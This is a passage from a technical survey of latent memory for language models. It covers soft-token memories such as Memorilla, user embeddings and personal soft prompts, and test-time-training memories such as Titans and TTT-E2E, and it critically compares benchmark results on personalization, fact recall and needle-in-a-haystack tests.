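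Memorilla's lead of 3.9 points over the full text on FactKG is therefore small enough that training could explain all of it. Memorilla still needs to be compared with an adapter trained on the same examples with the retrieved documents in the prompt as text, as ElasticMem was. Training alone is less likely to explain the result on PersonaMem-v2. Five simpler latent designs, which either ignored the question or kept only the 16 documents closest to it, scored at least nine points below Memorilla after the same training. A sixth design used the question when reading every document, as Memorilla does, and scored 43.3% against Memorilla's 44.0%. The gain on PersonaMem-v2 seems to depend on how a system reads the documents, and not only on training.

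### Memory in a text game

Memorilla's only test on an acting agent is TextWorld, a set of text games in which a player has 50 turns to reach a goal by exploring up to 65 rooms and finding and using objects. The agent was a frozen Qwen3-4B. After each turn, the program added that turn to the document store and computed eight new soft tokens. GRPO trained the memory module from scratch, with the game score as the reward.

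The agent won 24.2% of its attempts with Memorilla and 18.6% without it. With Memorilla, it won at least one of three attempts in 15 of 40 test games, compared with 10 without it. Only 30 of the 40 games were distinct, so the sample is small. Fallahpour and colleagues observed that with Memorilla the agent was less likely to walk in circles between rooms it had already seen.

In both conditions, the prompt also contained up to 4,096 tokens of the game's history as text, so the experiment tests latent memory as a supplement to text. It doesn't show whether the agent remembered more or just played better, because eight trained vectors can work like a learned instruction, such as to try unexplored exits first, regardless of what has happened in the game. An untrained module lowered the win rate to 15.3%, so the training mattered. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers would have to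 compare the latent memory with eight trained vectors that stay the same throughout the game.

### What a test against a frontier agent would need

The models that used these memories in the NextMem, ElasticMem and Memorilla experiments had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the comparisons includes a current frontier agent with its own text memory. These results may not carry over to stronger models. On PersonalizationV4, Qwen3-8B scored 65.78% with 50 retrieved conversations in its prompt but only 59.12% with all 200, about 50,000 tokens. Text memory is easier to outperform when long prompts make the model less accurate, and a stronger model would probably lose less accuracy.

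A useful test would run the same frontier model with each kind of memory over several weeks of real work. The text version should be able to write and revise notes, and to search and reopen the original transcripts, as current coding agents can. If the developers train the latent memory on earlier projects, they should train the text version on them too, and test both on new projects. The questions should cover exact strings and decisions that were later reversed, and none should be multiple choice.

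Outside researchers can't run this test on a closed model such as Claude, because its public interface doesn't accept soft tokens. The model's owner would have to run it, or researchers could use one of the largest open models instead.

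## User embeddings and soft prompts for personalization

A user embedding is one or a few learned vectors that summarize a person's history for a model. A service computes it from what the person has written, bought, watched or rated, and the model takes it as input with each request. A written profile summarizes the history in sentences, such as "prefers one-line commit messages". A system that retrieves past messages may have no summary and instead put a few of the person's own texts into the prompt. An adapter trained for each user stores the person's habits in extra weights, which the service must load whenever that person sends a request.

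Recommendation systems use user embeddings to choose which products or films to show. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls them the dominant choice for recommendation because they are efficient to search with and often rank items well. Researchers have since given similar embeddings to language models.

### From a prompt for a task to a prompt for a person

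The method grew out of prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced in 2021. A developer places trainable vectors $T$ before the input $X$ and adjusts only these vectors, by gradient descent, until the frozen model gives the right output $Y$ a high probability. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang published the same year, trains keys and values for every layer, the form that Cartridges later used for documents. Both methods originally adapted a model to a task. Hebert, Sayana and colleagues (2024), in *PERSOMA*, add soft tokens $P_u$ for the user $u$:

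$$\Pr(Y \mid [T;\, X]) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Pr(Y_u \mid [P_u;\, T;\, X])$$

A service could train $P_u$ separately for every person, but *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (2026) says this would take too many resources to be practical. In its recommender, the frozen model reads a person's history, and one hidden state serves as a summary of their preferences. The recommender adds a projection of that state to every shared prompt vector, so the prompt doesn't get longer. Most systems similarly train one network on many people's data and use it to compute the vectors for each new person.

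Like other latent memories, a personal soft prompt works only with the model it was trained for. *Don't Start Over* (2026) proposes a way to convert such prompts for a new model. *Personality Latents* (2026) optimizes one vector per person and connects it to several language models through separate adapters.

### From a log of actions to soft tokens

*User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a log of events, such as films with their genres and ratings. Each film, genre and rating ID has its own learned vector, and the system joins these into one vector per event. A small transformer, pretrained to predict the next event, turns the sequence of event vectors into user embeddings. The language model takes in these embeddings through cross-attention, with queries from the text and keys and values from the embeddings. An optional module reduces 50 event vectors to 16 with little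 effect on accuracy.

The baseline was PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google model fine-tuned on the same histories written as text. On Google reviews, User-LLM correctly named a person's favorite category of place 86.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the baseline, but it was slightly worse at predicting the next place. On films, both named the favorite genre correctly 78.7% of the time. The "favorite" is the category or genre that appears most often in the history, so a program with the full log could find it by counting.

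Ning and colleagues report a speedup of up to 78.1 times, though this is an estimate of saved computation, not a measured time. The estimate is for a history of 200 films, which takes 2,500 tokens as text and 32 as embeddings.

PERSOMA starts from text instead of IDs. A sentence encoder turns each film's title, description and rating into vectors, and a small adapter network converts them into soft tokens for PaLM 2 XXS. The model then has to list the genres that the person likes and dislikes. The scores are F1, which here combines how many of the listed genres are right with how many of the right genres the model listed:

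| Most recent films in the history | PERSOMA, frozen model | Text, fine-tuned model | Text, Gemini 1.5 Pro without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.335 | 0.221 |
| 50 | 0.541 | did not fit | 0.261 |

Text did slightly better whenever it fit in the model's input. Its lead was larger when Hebert and colleagues chose the 10 most popular films from each history instead of the most recent, with text scoring 0.393 and a fully fine-tuned PERSOMA 0.351. The large gain at 50 films comes from fitting more history into a small model. The text would have taken about 16,000 tokens, while the soft tokens and task prompt together took 130. Current models can easily read 16,000 tokens, so text could use the longer history too. The Gemini scores don't show how well it would do, because Gemini wasn't trained on the task.

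### Persona-Plug: a vector from past writing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, compute a new user vector for each request. A frozen encoder turns every past text into a vector $h_i$, and a second encoder turns the current request into a vector $x$. The system weights the past texts by their similarity to the request and adds them up:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(x^\top h_i)}{\sum_k \exp(x^\top h_k)}, \qquad P_u = \sum_i w_i\,\text{Proj}(h_i)$$

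The trained projector $\text{Proj}$ converts the result into the language model's input format. The frozen model, FlanT5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, then receives a trained instruction vector $I$ shared by all users, the user vector $P_u$, and the request.

LaMP, the benchmark from which Memorilla's headline and tweet tests came, asks a model to classify or write something as a particular person would. These are the test scores:

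| Task and measure | No history | Adapter per user | Best retrieval system | Persona-Plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.559 |
| Product ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.487 |
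| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.537 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words match a reference text. Persona-Plug scored highest on every task, but it had learned from other users' examples of each task, while the retrieval systems had trained only their search function, if anything. Showing the model four of a person's past tweets barely helped on the tweet task. Much of Persona-Plug's gain on that task, and of Memorilla's, may therefore come from training on the task.

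Liu and colleagues removed the shared vector $I$, and the system still beat the other methods. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from the user vectors. However, the projector could add the same general instruction to every user's vector, so removing $I$ doesn't separate the effect of task instructions from the effect of information about the user. Giving the model a different user's vector would be a better test.

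Using only the four most relevant past texts instead of the whole history lowered validation accuracy on movie tags from 0.565 to 0.492. Adding the single most relevant past text to the prompt, alongside the vector, improved results on five of the six tasks, so a vector of general habits and a concrete example apparently help in different ways.

The adapters for individual users did little better than using no history, probably because most people in LaMP have too few texts to train on. Liu and colleagues cite 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs and 18 TB of storage for the adapters on the whole benchmark, compared with about 100 hours and 150 GB for Persona-Plug.

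The ranking varies across evaluations. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on PersonaMem, a benchmark built from long conversation histories. With a single example, ROUGE-1 was 0.345 for a LoRA adapter, 0.295 for Persona-Plug and 0.251 for placing the example in the prompt. Here too, the model may have learned the expected phrasing more than the person's preferences.

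### ComMer: averaging compressed documents

Persona-Plug has to recompute its weights for every request. Zeldes, Zait and colleagues (2025), in *ComMer*, compute one set of soft tokens in advance. A frozen Gemma 2B with a LoRA adapter compresses each document separately, much as the in-context autoencoder does, and the system averages the results:

$$P_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(d_i)$$

The average stays the same size however many documents it includes, and adding a new document doesn't require reprocessing the earlier ones.

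Zeldes and colleagues tested ComMer on rewriting tweets and writing headlines in a person's style. Its predictions improved steadily as they added documents, up to eight tweets or four articles. On the tweets, ComMer also did better than a trained prompt combined with the documents as text when both were limited to 128 tokens.

The result was the opposite on PerLTQA, which asks about facts in the memories of fictional people. Each added document made ComMer's answers worse, while a model that read the documents as text could ignore the irrelevant ones. Zeldes and colleagues suggest that averaging strengthens what the documents have in common and cancels what is particular to each. Roughly, if nine out of ten documents show the same habit, the average keeps nine-tenths of that signal, but only a tenth of the signal from a name that appears in one document. The preference for one-line commit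 messages might therefore survive averaging if it shows in many sessions, but the access key almost certainly wouldn't.

### Preferences and facts in the same benchmark

In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) test both kinds of question on one system. Each person has a matrix of vectors, called slots, trained by gradient descent to help the frozen model predict that person's conversation history. A network shared by all users then selects from the slots based on the question and produces eight soft tokens. One person's slots hold about 65,000 numbers, or 131 KB at 16 bits each, about as much disk space as the history would take as text.

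These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly on PersonaMem, with 20 users and histories of about 26,000 tokens:

| Question about | Full history | Retrieved text | Adapter per user | Latent Personal Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the user stated | 46.6 | 52.7 | 33.6 | 35.6 |
| How a preference changed | 73.4 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| Why it changed | 81.8 | 64.9 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
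| Suitable recommendations | 41.8 | 41.8 | 30.9 | 45.5 |
| New situations | 59.6 | 46.9 | 35.1 | 54.4 |
| New ideas | 6.5 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| All questions, as reported | 53.3 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 48.2 |

The slots nearly matched the full history on changes of preference but scored 17 points below retrieved text on stated facts. Das and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding a separate store for facts.

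The reported total for retrieved text, 44.5%, doesn't match its category scores, which average 48.4% when weighted by the number of questions. The totals in the other columns are consistent with their category scores. If the category scores for retrieved text are right, retrieval was as accurate overall as the slots.

The multiple-choice format probably also helps on the questions about reasons, because a model with only general information about a user can pick the most plausible option. Even a fixed soft prompt trained for each user, the weakest method overall at 31.2%, got 53.5% of these questions right. On LoCoMo, where the model had to write its own answers, Latent Personal Memory scored 33.3%, compared with 51.4% for retrieved text and 71.1% for the full history. Das and colleagues list no score for a model without memory, so it is unclear how much of the 33.3% came from the slots.

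### When a preference is wrong

Suppose an assistant has learned that the developer in the example session likes one-line commit messages. The developer objects that this was only for a prototype and that the main project needs full explanations.

With a written profile, the agent replaces one sentence with one that states the new limit on where the preference applies, and the developer can read the result. The old preference may still return if a program later rewrites the profile from past sessions or a search retrieves the original remark. The service therefore has to store the correction as a separate record and mark the old remark as outdated.

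A developer can't edit a user embedding by replacing a sentence, as they could with plain-text memory, and soft tokens are hard to translate into words. Das and colleagues call their slots interpretable, citing as evidence that each person's slots form a distinct cluster and that people with similar habits tend to have similar slots. These patterns can help distinguish users, but they don't show a developer which number to change.

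A service's other options depend on how it made the vector. The procedures below follow from the designs, but how well they would work is uncertain.

ComMer's average allows exact subtraction. If the service still has document $d$ or its compressed form, it can compute

$$P_u' = \frac{n\,P_u - C(d)}{n-1}$$

However, the preference is probably in more than one document. If the agent has written one-line commits in 40 of 50 sessions since the remark, the service would have to subtract all 40 and lose everything else they contributed. Adding a document that states the correction would give that document a weight of only one in 51.

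With Persona-Plug, the service can delete past texts and recompute the vector at the next request, without training. But the vector is computed from examples of a person's work, so a sentence such as "I don't want one-line messages" may not have the intended effect. Replacing the old commit messages with longer ones would be more likely to work. Latent Personal Memory would need further gradient steps, and the service would probably have to retrain that person's slots on an edited history to remove the old preference reliably.

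With User-LLM, a service can fix a wrong log entry, such as a five-star rating that should have been one star, by correcting it and rerunning the encoder. A wrong conclusion drawn from an accurate log is harder to fix. For example, someone may have watched 30 horror films only because their partner likes them. A written profile can include that explanation, but the log has no place for it, and deleting the films would falsify the history.

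The service could also leave the vector unchanged and add the correction to the prompt as text, which would give the model two conflicting signals. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) studies a similar conflict, between a learned user prefix and an explicit style instruction, and designs the prefix so that the two can be balanced. But weakening the whole prefix would presumably also weaken the preferences that are still correct.

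BLUE, a system by Tan and colleagues, avoids part of the problem by having a small language model write a profile of the user, which an embedding model then turns into a vector. Training rewards profiles whose vectors lie close to the next item the person chose, and profiles from which the language model can pick that item out of a list. Tan and colleagues report that BLUE ranks products and places better than strong baselines, including in categories it was not trained on. A person could correct the profile in words, and the service would then compute a new vector from it. The correction might not take full effect at once, because one of BLUE's two user vectors also includes the person's ten most recent interactions.

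## How memory trained during use works, from Titans to end-to-end test-time training

Test-time training updates some of a network's weights while the model reads. Those weights are the memory, and they change with every token or every thousand tokens, whereas a user embedding changes only when a service recomputes or retrains it.

In the most common form, the memory is a small network that takes a key vector and outputs a value vector. To store a key-value pair, the program runs the network on the key, compares the output with the value and updates the weights with a gradient step that reduces the error. To read, it runs the network on a query without changing the weights. The memory has a fixed size because the network keeps no list of past pairs.

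### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a network $\mathcal{M}$ of one or more layers as the memory. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector $x_t$ into a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, as in attention. The loss is the squared recall error:

$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The memory then changes in two steps:

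$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

$\theta_t$ is the step size, $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous update carries over, and $\alpha_t$ is a forgetting gate between 0 and 1. All three depend on the current token. To read from memory, the model computes $\mathcal{M}_t(q_t)$. Ordinary training sets the three matrices and how the model computes $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$. During use, only $\mathcal{M}$ keeps changing.

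Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient the "surprise" of a token. For a single-matrix memory with keys of length one, the size of the gradient is exactly twice the recall error. So a token is surprising if the memory doesn't yet return its value, whether or not anyone will need it later. The access key in the example session would probably cause a large update, and so would every commit hash and random file name.

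The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ is momentum. Behrouz and colleagues argue that it helps the memory keep what follows a surprising moment, even if the later tokens aren't surprising themselves. The equation doesn't obviously do this, because it reapplies part of the earlier token's update and adds nothing to the later token's own. Momentum still helped, since removing it raised perplexity from 27.01 to 28.98. Removing the forgetting gate raised it to 29.04, and replacing the deep network with a single matrix raised it to 28.49.

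The forgetting gate weakens the whole memory at once, so it can't remove SQLite and leave the rest alone. The weakening also compounds with each token. If $\alpha_t$ averaged just 0.0001, then by token 30,000 a matrix memory would retain about 7% of what it wrote at token 4,000, even without any other writes. The model therefore has to learn to keep $\alpha_t$ very close to zero over long stretches.

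To use the GPU efficiently, Titans splits the text into chunks and computes the gradients for all tokens in a chunk from the weights at the start of that chunk.

### Interference in a memory of four numbers

The smallest useful example is a memory that consists of one 2 × 2 matrix, starts at zero and has no momentum or forgetting. With a step size of 0.5, the factor of 2 in the gradient cancels, and each write becomes

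$$M \leftarrow M - (Mk - v)\,k^\top$$

The first pair has key $(1, 0)$ and value $(2, 0)$. After one write, the memory returns exactly $(2, 0)$ for this key.

The second pair has key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and value $(0, 1)$. Before the write, the memory returns $(1.2, 0)$ for this key, so the error is $(1.2, -1)$. The update gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 & -0.96 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

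The memory now returns exactly $(0, 1)$ for the second key, but interference from the second write has changed its answer for the first key from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.28, 0.6)$. The first answer moved by $-0.6$ times the error, where 0.6 is the dot product of the two keys. A write therefore changes an old answer more when the keys are more alike and when the error it corrects is larger.

Keys at right angles to one another don't interfere, but there can be only as many of them as each key has numbers. With 1,536 numbers per key, the limit is 1,536 keys, while the example session writes 30,000. Interference is useful when a new key is identical to an old one, because the new value then replaces the old value, as in ARMT's matrix.

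Lack of space didn't cause the error in this example, because another 2 × 2 matrix returns both values exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1.5 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient step missed it because it reduced the error on the newest pair only.

### Linear attention, DeltaNet and MIRAS

Several layers that researchers designed as cheaper replacements for attention turn out to be memories of this kind. Linear attention adds $v k^\top$ to a matrix for every token. The gradient step gives the same result if the program always computes the gradient at the starting weights of zero, as though the memory were still empty. DeltaNet computes the gradient at the current weights, so for a matrix it is the rule in the worked example. The two methods make different errors:

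| How the memory stores the two pairs | First answer, should be (2, 0) | Second answer, should be (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (2, 0.6) | (1.2, 1) |
| DeltaNet | (1.28, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Best fit to both pairs | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |

Linear attention never subtracts anything, so each answer includes part of the other value. DeltaNet always gets the newest pair right at this step size but recalls older ones less accurately. Titans behaves like linear attention within a chunk, so if both pairs in this example fell into the same chunk, the result would be the first row of the table, not the second.

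Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, explain what a gradient step trades off. The new weights $W_t$ are the solution to

$$W_t = \arg\min_W\ \big\langle W - W_{t-1},\ \nabla\ell(W_{t-1}; k_t, v_t)\big\rangle + \frac{1}{2\eta_t}\lVert W - W_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

where $\eta_t$ is now the step size. The first term favors weights that reduce the error on the newest pair, and the second penalizes moving away from the old weights. Earlier pairs don't appear in the formula, which protects them only by keeping the weights close to where they were.

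The MIRAS framework describes a layer by four choices. The first is the structure of the memory, such as a matrix or a deeper network. The second is the objective that each write improves, called the attentional bias. The third is a retention rule, which limits how far new content displaces old. The fourth is the algorithm that carries out the update, such as gradient descent.

| Layer | Structure | Objective | Decay of old content | Algorithm |
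|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | All keys and values | Squared error | None | Appends each pair |
| Linear attention | Matrix | Dot product | None | Gradient descent |
| DeltaNet | Matrix | Squared error | None | Gradient descent |
| Gated DeltaNet | Matrix | Squared error | Yes | Gradient descent |
| Titans | Network | Squared error | Yes | Gradient descent with momentum |

Titans with a single matrix and no momentum is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet. One small difference is that Titans computes the recall error before weakening the old content, while Gated DeltaNet computes it afterwards.

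The framework also points to combinations that nobody had tried. The existing Mesa layer minimizes the error on all past pairs together, with a penalty on large weights. In the worked example, a small enough penalty would bring it very close to the matrix that returns both values. But a long text can contain more pairs than the matrix can fit.

Behrouz and colleagues built three new models by changing the objective or the retention rule. Moneta replaces the squared error with other powers of the error, and Memora keeps its weights in the form of a probability distribution. Yaad limits the effect of outliers with an update that stops growing once the error passes a threshold.

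This limit helps preserve old content but makes the memory store new content less accurately. Suppose the memory in the worked example already returns $(2, 0)$ for the first key, and a rule of this kind limits the second correction to length 1. The answer for the first key then moves only to about $(1.54, 0.38)$, but the answer for the second reaches only $(0.43, 0.64)$. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, gives a single typo in a large document as an example of an input that should not have an outsized effect on Yaad. The limit may affect a randomly generated access key that appears once in much the same way.

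### Three ways to join the memory to attention

The compressed memory in Titans works alongside attention over recent text, which is exact. Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements.

In "memory as a context", the program splits the text into segments. Before processing each segment, it queries the memory with the segment's tokens and puts the results in front of those tokens. Attention then covers both, so the model can ignore retrieved content that doesn't help. The memory stores the output of attention, not the raw text. Behrouz and colleagues describe this as a generalization of the Recurrent Memory Transformer, with a trainable network in place of a few vectors.

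In "memory as a gate", the memory and attention process the text separately, with attention limited to a sliding window of recent tokens, and a gate combines their outputs. In "memory as a layer", the memory processes the text first, and sliding-window attention then processes the memory's output. Most models that mix attention with recurrent layers also stack them in sequence. "Memory as a layer" trained fastest because it could use highly optimized attention software.

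All three versions add a few learned vectors at the start of the input. Titans calls them "persistent memory", but they store general knowledge about a task learned during training and keep nothing from a session.

The largest models had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on eight short tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.21 | 48.6 |
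| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 51.4 |
| Titans memory without attention | 20.04 | 51.5 |
| Memory as a context | 19.93 | 52.5 |
| Memory as a gate | 18.61 | 52.5 |
| Memory as a layer | 19.07 | 50.9 |

The eight tests mostly measure common sense on short questions, so they show that the design makes a good small language model but hardly test long-term memory. On long texts, the memory-as-a-context variant did best of the three.

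### TTT-E2E: training on the next token

A Titans memory learns to match keys with values, on the assumption that this will help the model predict text. TTT-E2E, from December 2025, trains directly on prediction. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, start from a transformer whose attention covers a sliding window of about 8,000 tokens. As it reads, the model predicts each next token, and after every batch of $b$ tokens, about 1,000 in the main experiments, it takes one gradient step on its average prediction loss:

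$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}), \qquad \ell_t(W) = -\log p_W(x_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The weights $W$ belong to the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the model's blocks. Everything else stays fixed during use, because updating the attention layers as well made training unstable. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training.

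The example session would take about 30 gradient steps. By token 30,000, the attention window reaches back to about token 22,000. The window still includes the switch to PostgreSQL, but the model has to rely mainly on its changed weights for the access key, the commit preference and the choice of SQLite.

Taking gradient steps on recent text is an old idea, known as dynamic evaluation. TTT-E2E adds a way to prepare the model for those steps. Training runs the whole procedure on each sequence, updates included, and adjusts the starting weights to lower the resulting loss, which requires computing gradients through earlier gradient steps. In a small experiment without attention, on texts only 128 tokens long, test-time training barely helped an ordinarily trained model, but a model prepared this way did almost as well as one with full attention.

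A larger memory helps on long texts. TTT-E2E updates 88 million of the model's 760 million weights, compared with 18 million in an intermediate version that updates a small network in every block. It also takes half the time, 0.0086 seconds per 1,000 tokens against 0.017 on an H100 GPU, because the gradients pass through fewer blocks. A KV cache of 88 million numbers would cover only about 1,200 tokens if each attention head stores its own keys and values. When Tandon and colleagues updated only one or three of the 24 layers, the model fell behind full attention as texts grew longer. It kept up when they updated six, and updating 12 was no better.

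### Language modeling, speed and training cost

The direct objective improved predictions. Models with 760 million weights and 8,000 tokens of context had a loss of 2.827 without test-time training, 2.818 with key-value matching and 2.805 with TTT-E2E. Perplexity was about 2% lower with TTT-E2E than without test-time training.

The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens and tested on books. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention, by about the same margin, at every context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the context grew. Part of their decline may be due to training, because batches at the longest contexts held fewer sequences, which made the gradients noisier.

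Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention came from tokens early in the text. Memory can't explain the lead on the first thousand tokens, because the model predicts them before it has taken any gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights do better because they only need to suit the next batch, and later updates will handle the rest. Near the end of the context, the two models were almost level. That is still a good result for a model with an 8,000-token window, because the same design without test-time training did worst of all at 128,000 tokens. However, full attention was far better at finding hidden strings.

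TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100. Its time per token stays constant as the context grows, as it does for other models with a fixed-size state. When generating text, it runs at the speed of sliding-window attention until it has generated a full batch of tokens, then pauses to take a gradient step on them. An agent's mistaken conclusion can therefore enter the weights the same way a developer's instruction can.

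The weak point of end-to-end test-time training is its training speed. On an H200 GPU, training was 1.2 times as fast as with full attention at 128,000 tokens but 3.4 times slower at 8,000, and developers do most of their training on short texts. The method needs gradients of gradients, which the standard fast attention software doesn't support. Tandon and colleagues propose writing software that does, or converting an ordinary pretrained transformer so that the slow procedure takes up only a small part of training, but they had tried neither.

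### What has reached released models

Simpler matrix memories have been tested at the largest scale. Tandon and colleagues cite two large-scale examples, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which uses Mamba 2 layers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, which uses a form of Gated DeltaNet. Both models have been released, and both combine these layers with attention layers. In MIRAS terms, they already have a memory that trains during use, though it consists of matrices and a fixed formula serves as the gradient step.

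There is less evidence that products use the deeper memories. Neither Google's post on Titans and MIRAS nor The Decoder's *Google outlines MIRAS and Titans, a possible path toward continuously learning AI* mentions a product that uses either one. Google could be using Titans without having announced it.

### After the session ends

In the TTT-E2E experiments, the model starts each text from the same weights, so it loses what it learned from the previous one. This is a narrower problem than the one NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* uses to introduce the method, which is that models keep repeating their mistakes. Titans also includes no procedure for saving its memory. Its forgetting gate can erase surprising information later in the same text, even though Google's post describes "permanent storage" for that information.

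A program could save the changed weights and load them the next day. In the 760-million-weight model, the changed weights would take 176 MB at 16 bits each, about 1,300 times the size of the example session's transcript. The program would also have to save the attention window or force a final gradient step, because the last tokens of a session, up to 1,000 of them, may not have filled a batch and so may not have updated the weights. A service would have to load the right weights with every request, as it would with adapters for individual users.

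It is uncertain how well the weights would work after weeks of such use. Tandon and colleagues trained their models on sequences of at most 128,000 tokens, or about 128 gradient steps. At 30,000 tokens a day, the developer in the example would pass that length on the fifth day.

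## How well memory trained during use recalls details

A memory stored in a model's weights can improve its predictions without letting it repeat a string it has read. Published recall tests of Titans and TTT-E2E seem to contradict each other. Titans models returned nearly every string hidden in 16,000-token texts, while TTT-E2E returned almost none of the strings outside its attention window.

Both sets of results come from RULER, a benchmark that extends the needle-in-a-haystack test. Its single-needle tasks contain one hidden string, either a pass key, a number or a UUID. A UUID is an identifier with 32 hexadecimal digits, so the UUID task is the closest to the access key in the example session. In the tasks with several needles, the model has to return one of several labeled strings (multi-key), several of them (multi-query), or every string that shares one label (multi-value).

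### Titans on texts of up to 16,000 tokens

Behrouz and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 4,000 tokens and tested whether they could find a single needle in texts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The paper doesn't explain its third needle type, S-NIAH-W. These are the percentages correct at 16,000 tokens.

| Model | Pass key | Number | S-NIAH-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT, an earlier memory trained by gradient steps | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
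| Mamba 2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans memory without attention | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Memory as a context | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| Memory as a gate | 97.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Memory as a layer | 97.8 | 96.4 | 90.4 |

The Titans model that uses memory without attention is the most informative case, because a needle from early in the text can reach the answer only through the memory. It returned about 80% of the harder needles in texts four times as long as those it was trained on. This is good evidence that a small network can store exact strings while processing text.

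The needle table doesn't list a model size, but it was probably 400 million weights. In the paper's table on the effect of removing parts of the design, the four Titans versions have long-text scores equal to the averages of their needle scores, and perplexities equal to the averages for the 400-million-weight models.

The paper's text describes these long-text scores as BABILong results, but the match implies that they measure needle recall at 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. For the memory without attention, removing the forgetting gate lowered the average from 92.7% to 85.6%. Removing momentum instead lowered it to 87.1%, and replacing the deep network with a single matrix lowered it to 85.3%. Behrouz and colleagues credit the gate and momentum for the lead over TTT, which has neither. But TTT averaged 50.5%, so something else must also contribute to the gap unless the two parts matter far more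 together than separately.

The table has no ordinary transformer, so it shows an advantage over other fixed-size memories but gives no comparison with full attention.

### The claim of more than two million tokens

According to the paper's abstract, Titans can scale to a context window of more than 2 million tokens, with higher accuracy than the baselines on needle tests. The needle table stops at 16,000 tokens, so the evidence for this claim must come from BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed to answer simple questions through old books. Behrouz and colleagues chart their BABILong scores but don't state an accuracy at 2 million tokens when they discuss the chart.

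In a comparison it calls few-shot, the Titans paper reports that Titans beat GPT-4, Llama-3.1-8B and several recurrent models of 3 to 9 billion weights. It also reports that a small memory-as-a-context model, fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks, outperformed RMT and Mamba models of about the same size that had also trained on the tasks, as well as GPT-4 and two open models with 70 and 72 billion weights. The fine-tuned model also beat Llama-3.1-8B with text search, reportedly using about 70 times fewer weights. That implies roughly 115 million weights, fewer than in the smallest model the paper lists.

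Titans' win over GPT-4 has the same weakness as the earlier BABILong results for recurrent models, because only Titans was fine-tuned on the tasks. Its win over RMT is a fairer comparison, since both models were fine-tuned, and suggests that a network stores information better than a few vectors do. But after fine-tuning on the tasks, even a high score at 2 million tokens would be weak evidence that the model keeps an access key.

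### TTT-E2E at 128,000 tokens

Tandon and colleagues ran the three single-needle tasks on models with 3 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on books at a length of 128,000 tokens. They included TTT-KVB, whose memory learns to match keys with values. They say that Titans follows a similar construction, but they didn't test Titans itself. The table gives the percentage correct at two lengths:

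| Model | Pass key, 32K | Pass key, 128K | Number, 32K | Number, 128K | UUID, 32K | UUID, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 99 | 100 | 86 | 67 | 64 |
| Full attention in every sixth layer | 88 | 21 | 99 | 29 | 32 | 6 |
| Sliding window only | 26 | 7 | 28 | 5 | 24 | 5 |
| TTT-KVB | 22 | 1 | 27 | 5 | 23 | 4 |
| TTT-E2E | 24 | 6 | 28 | 5 | 24 | 3 |

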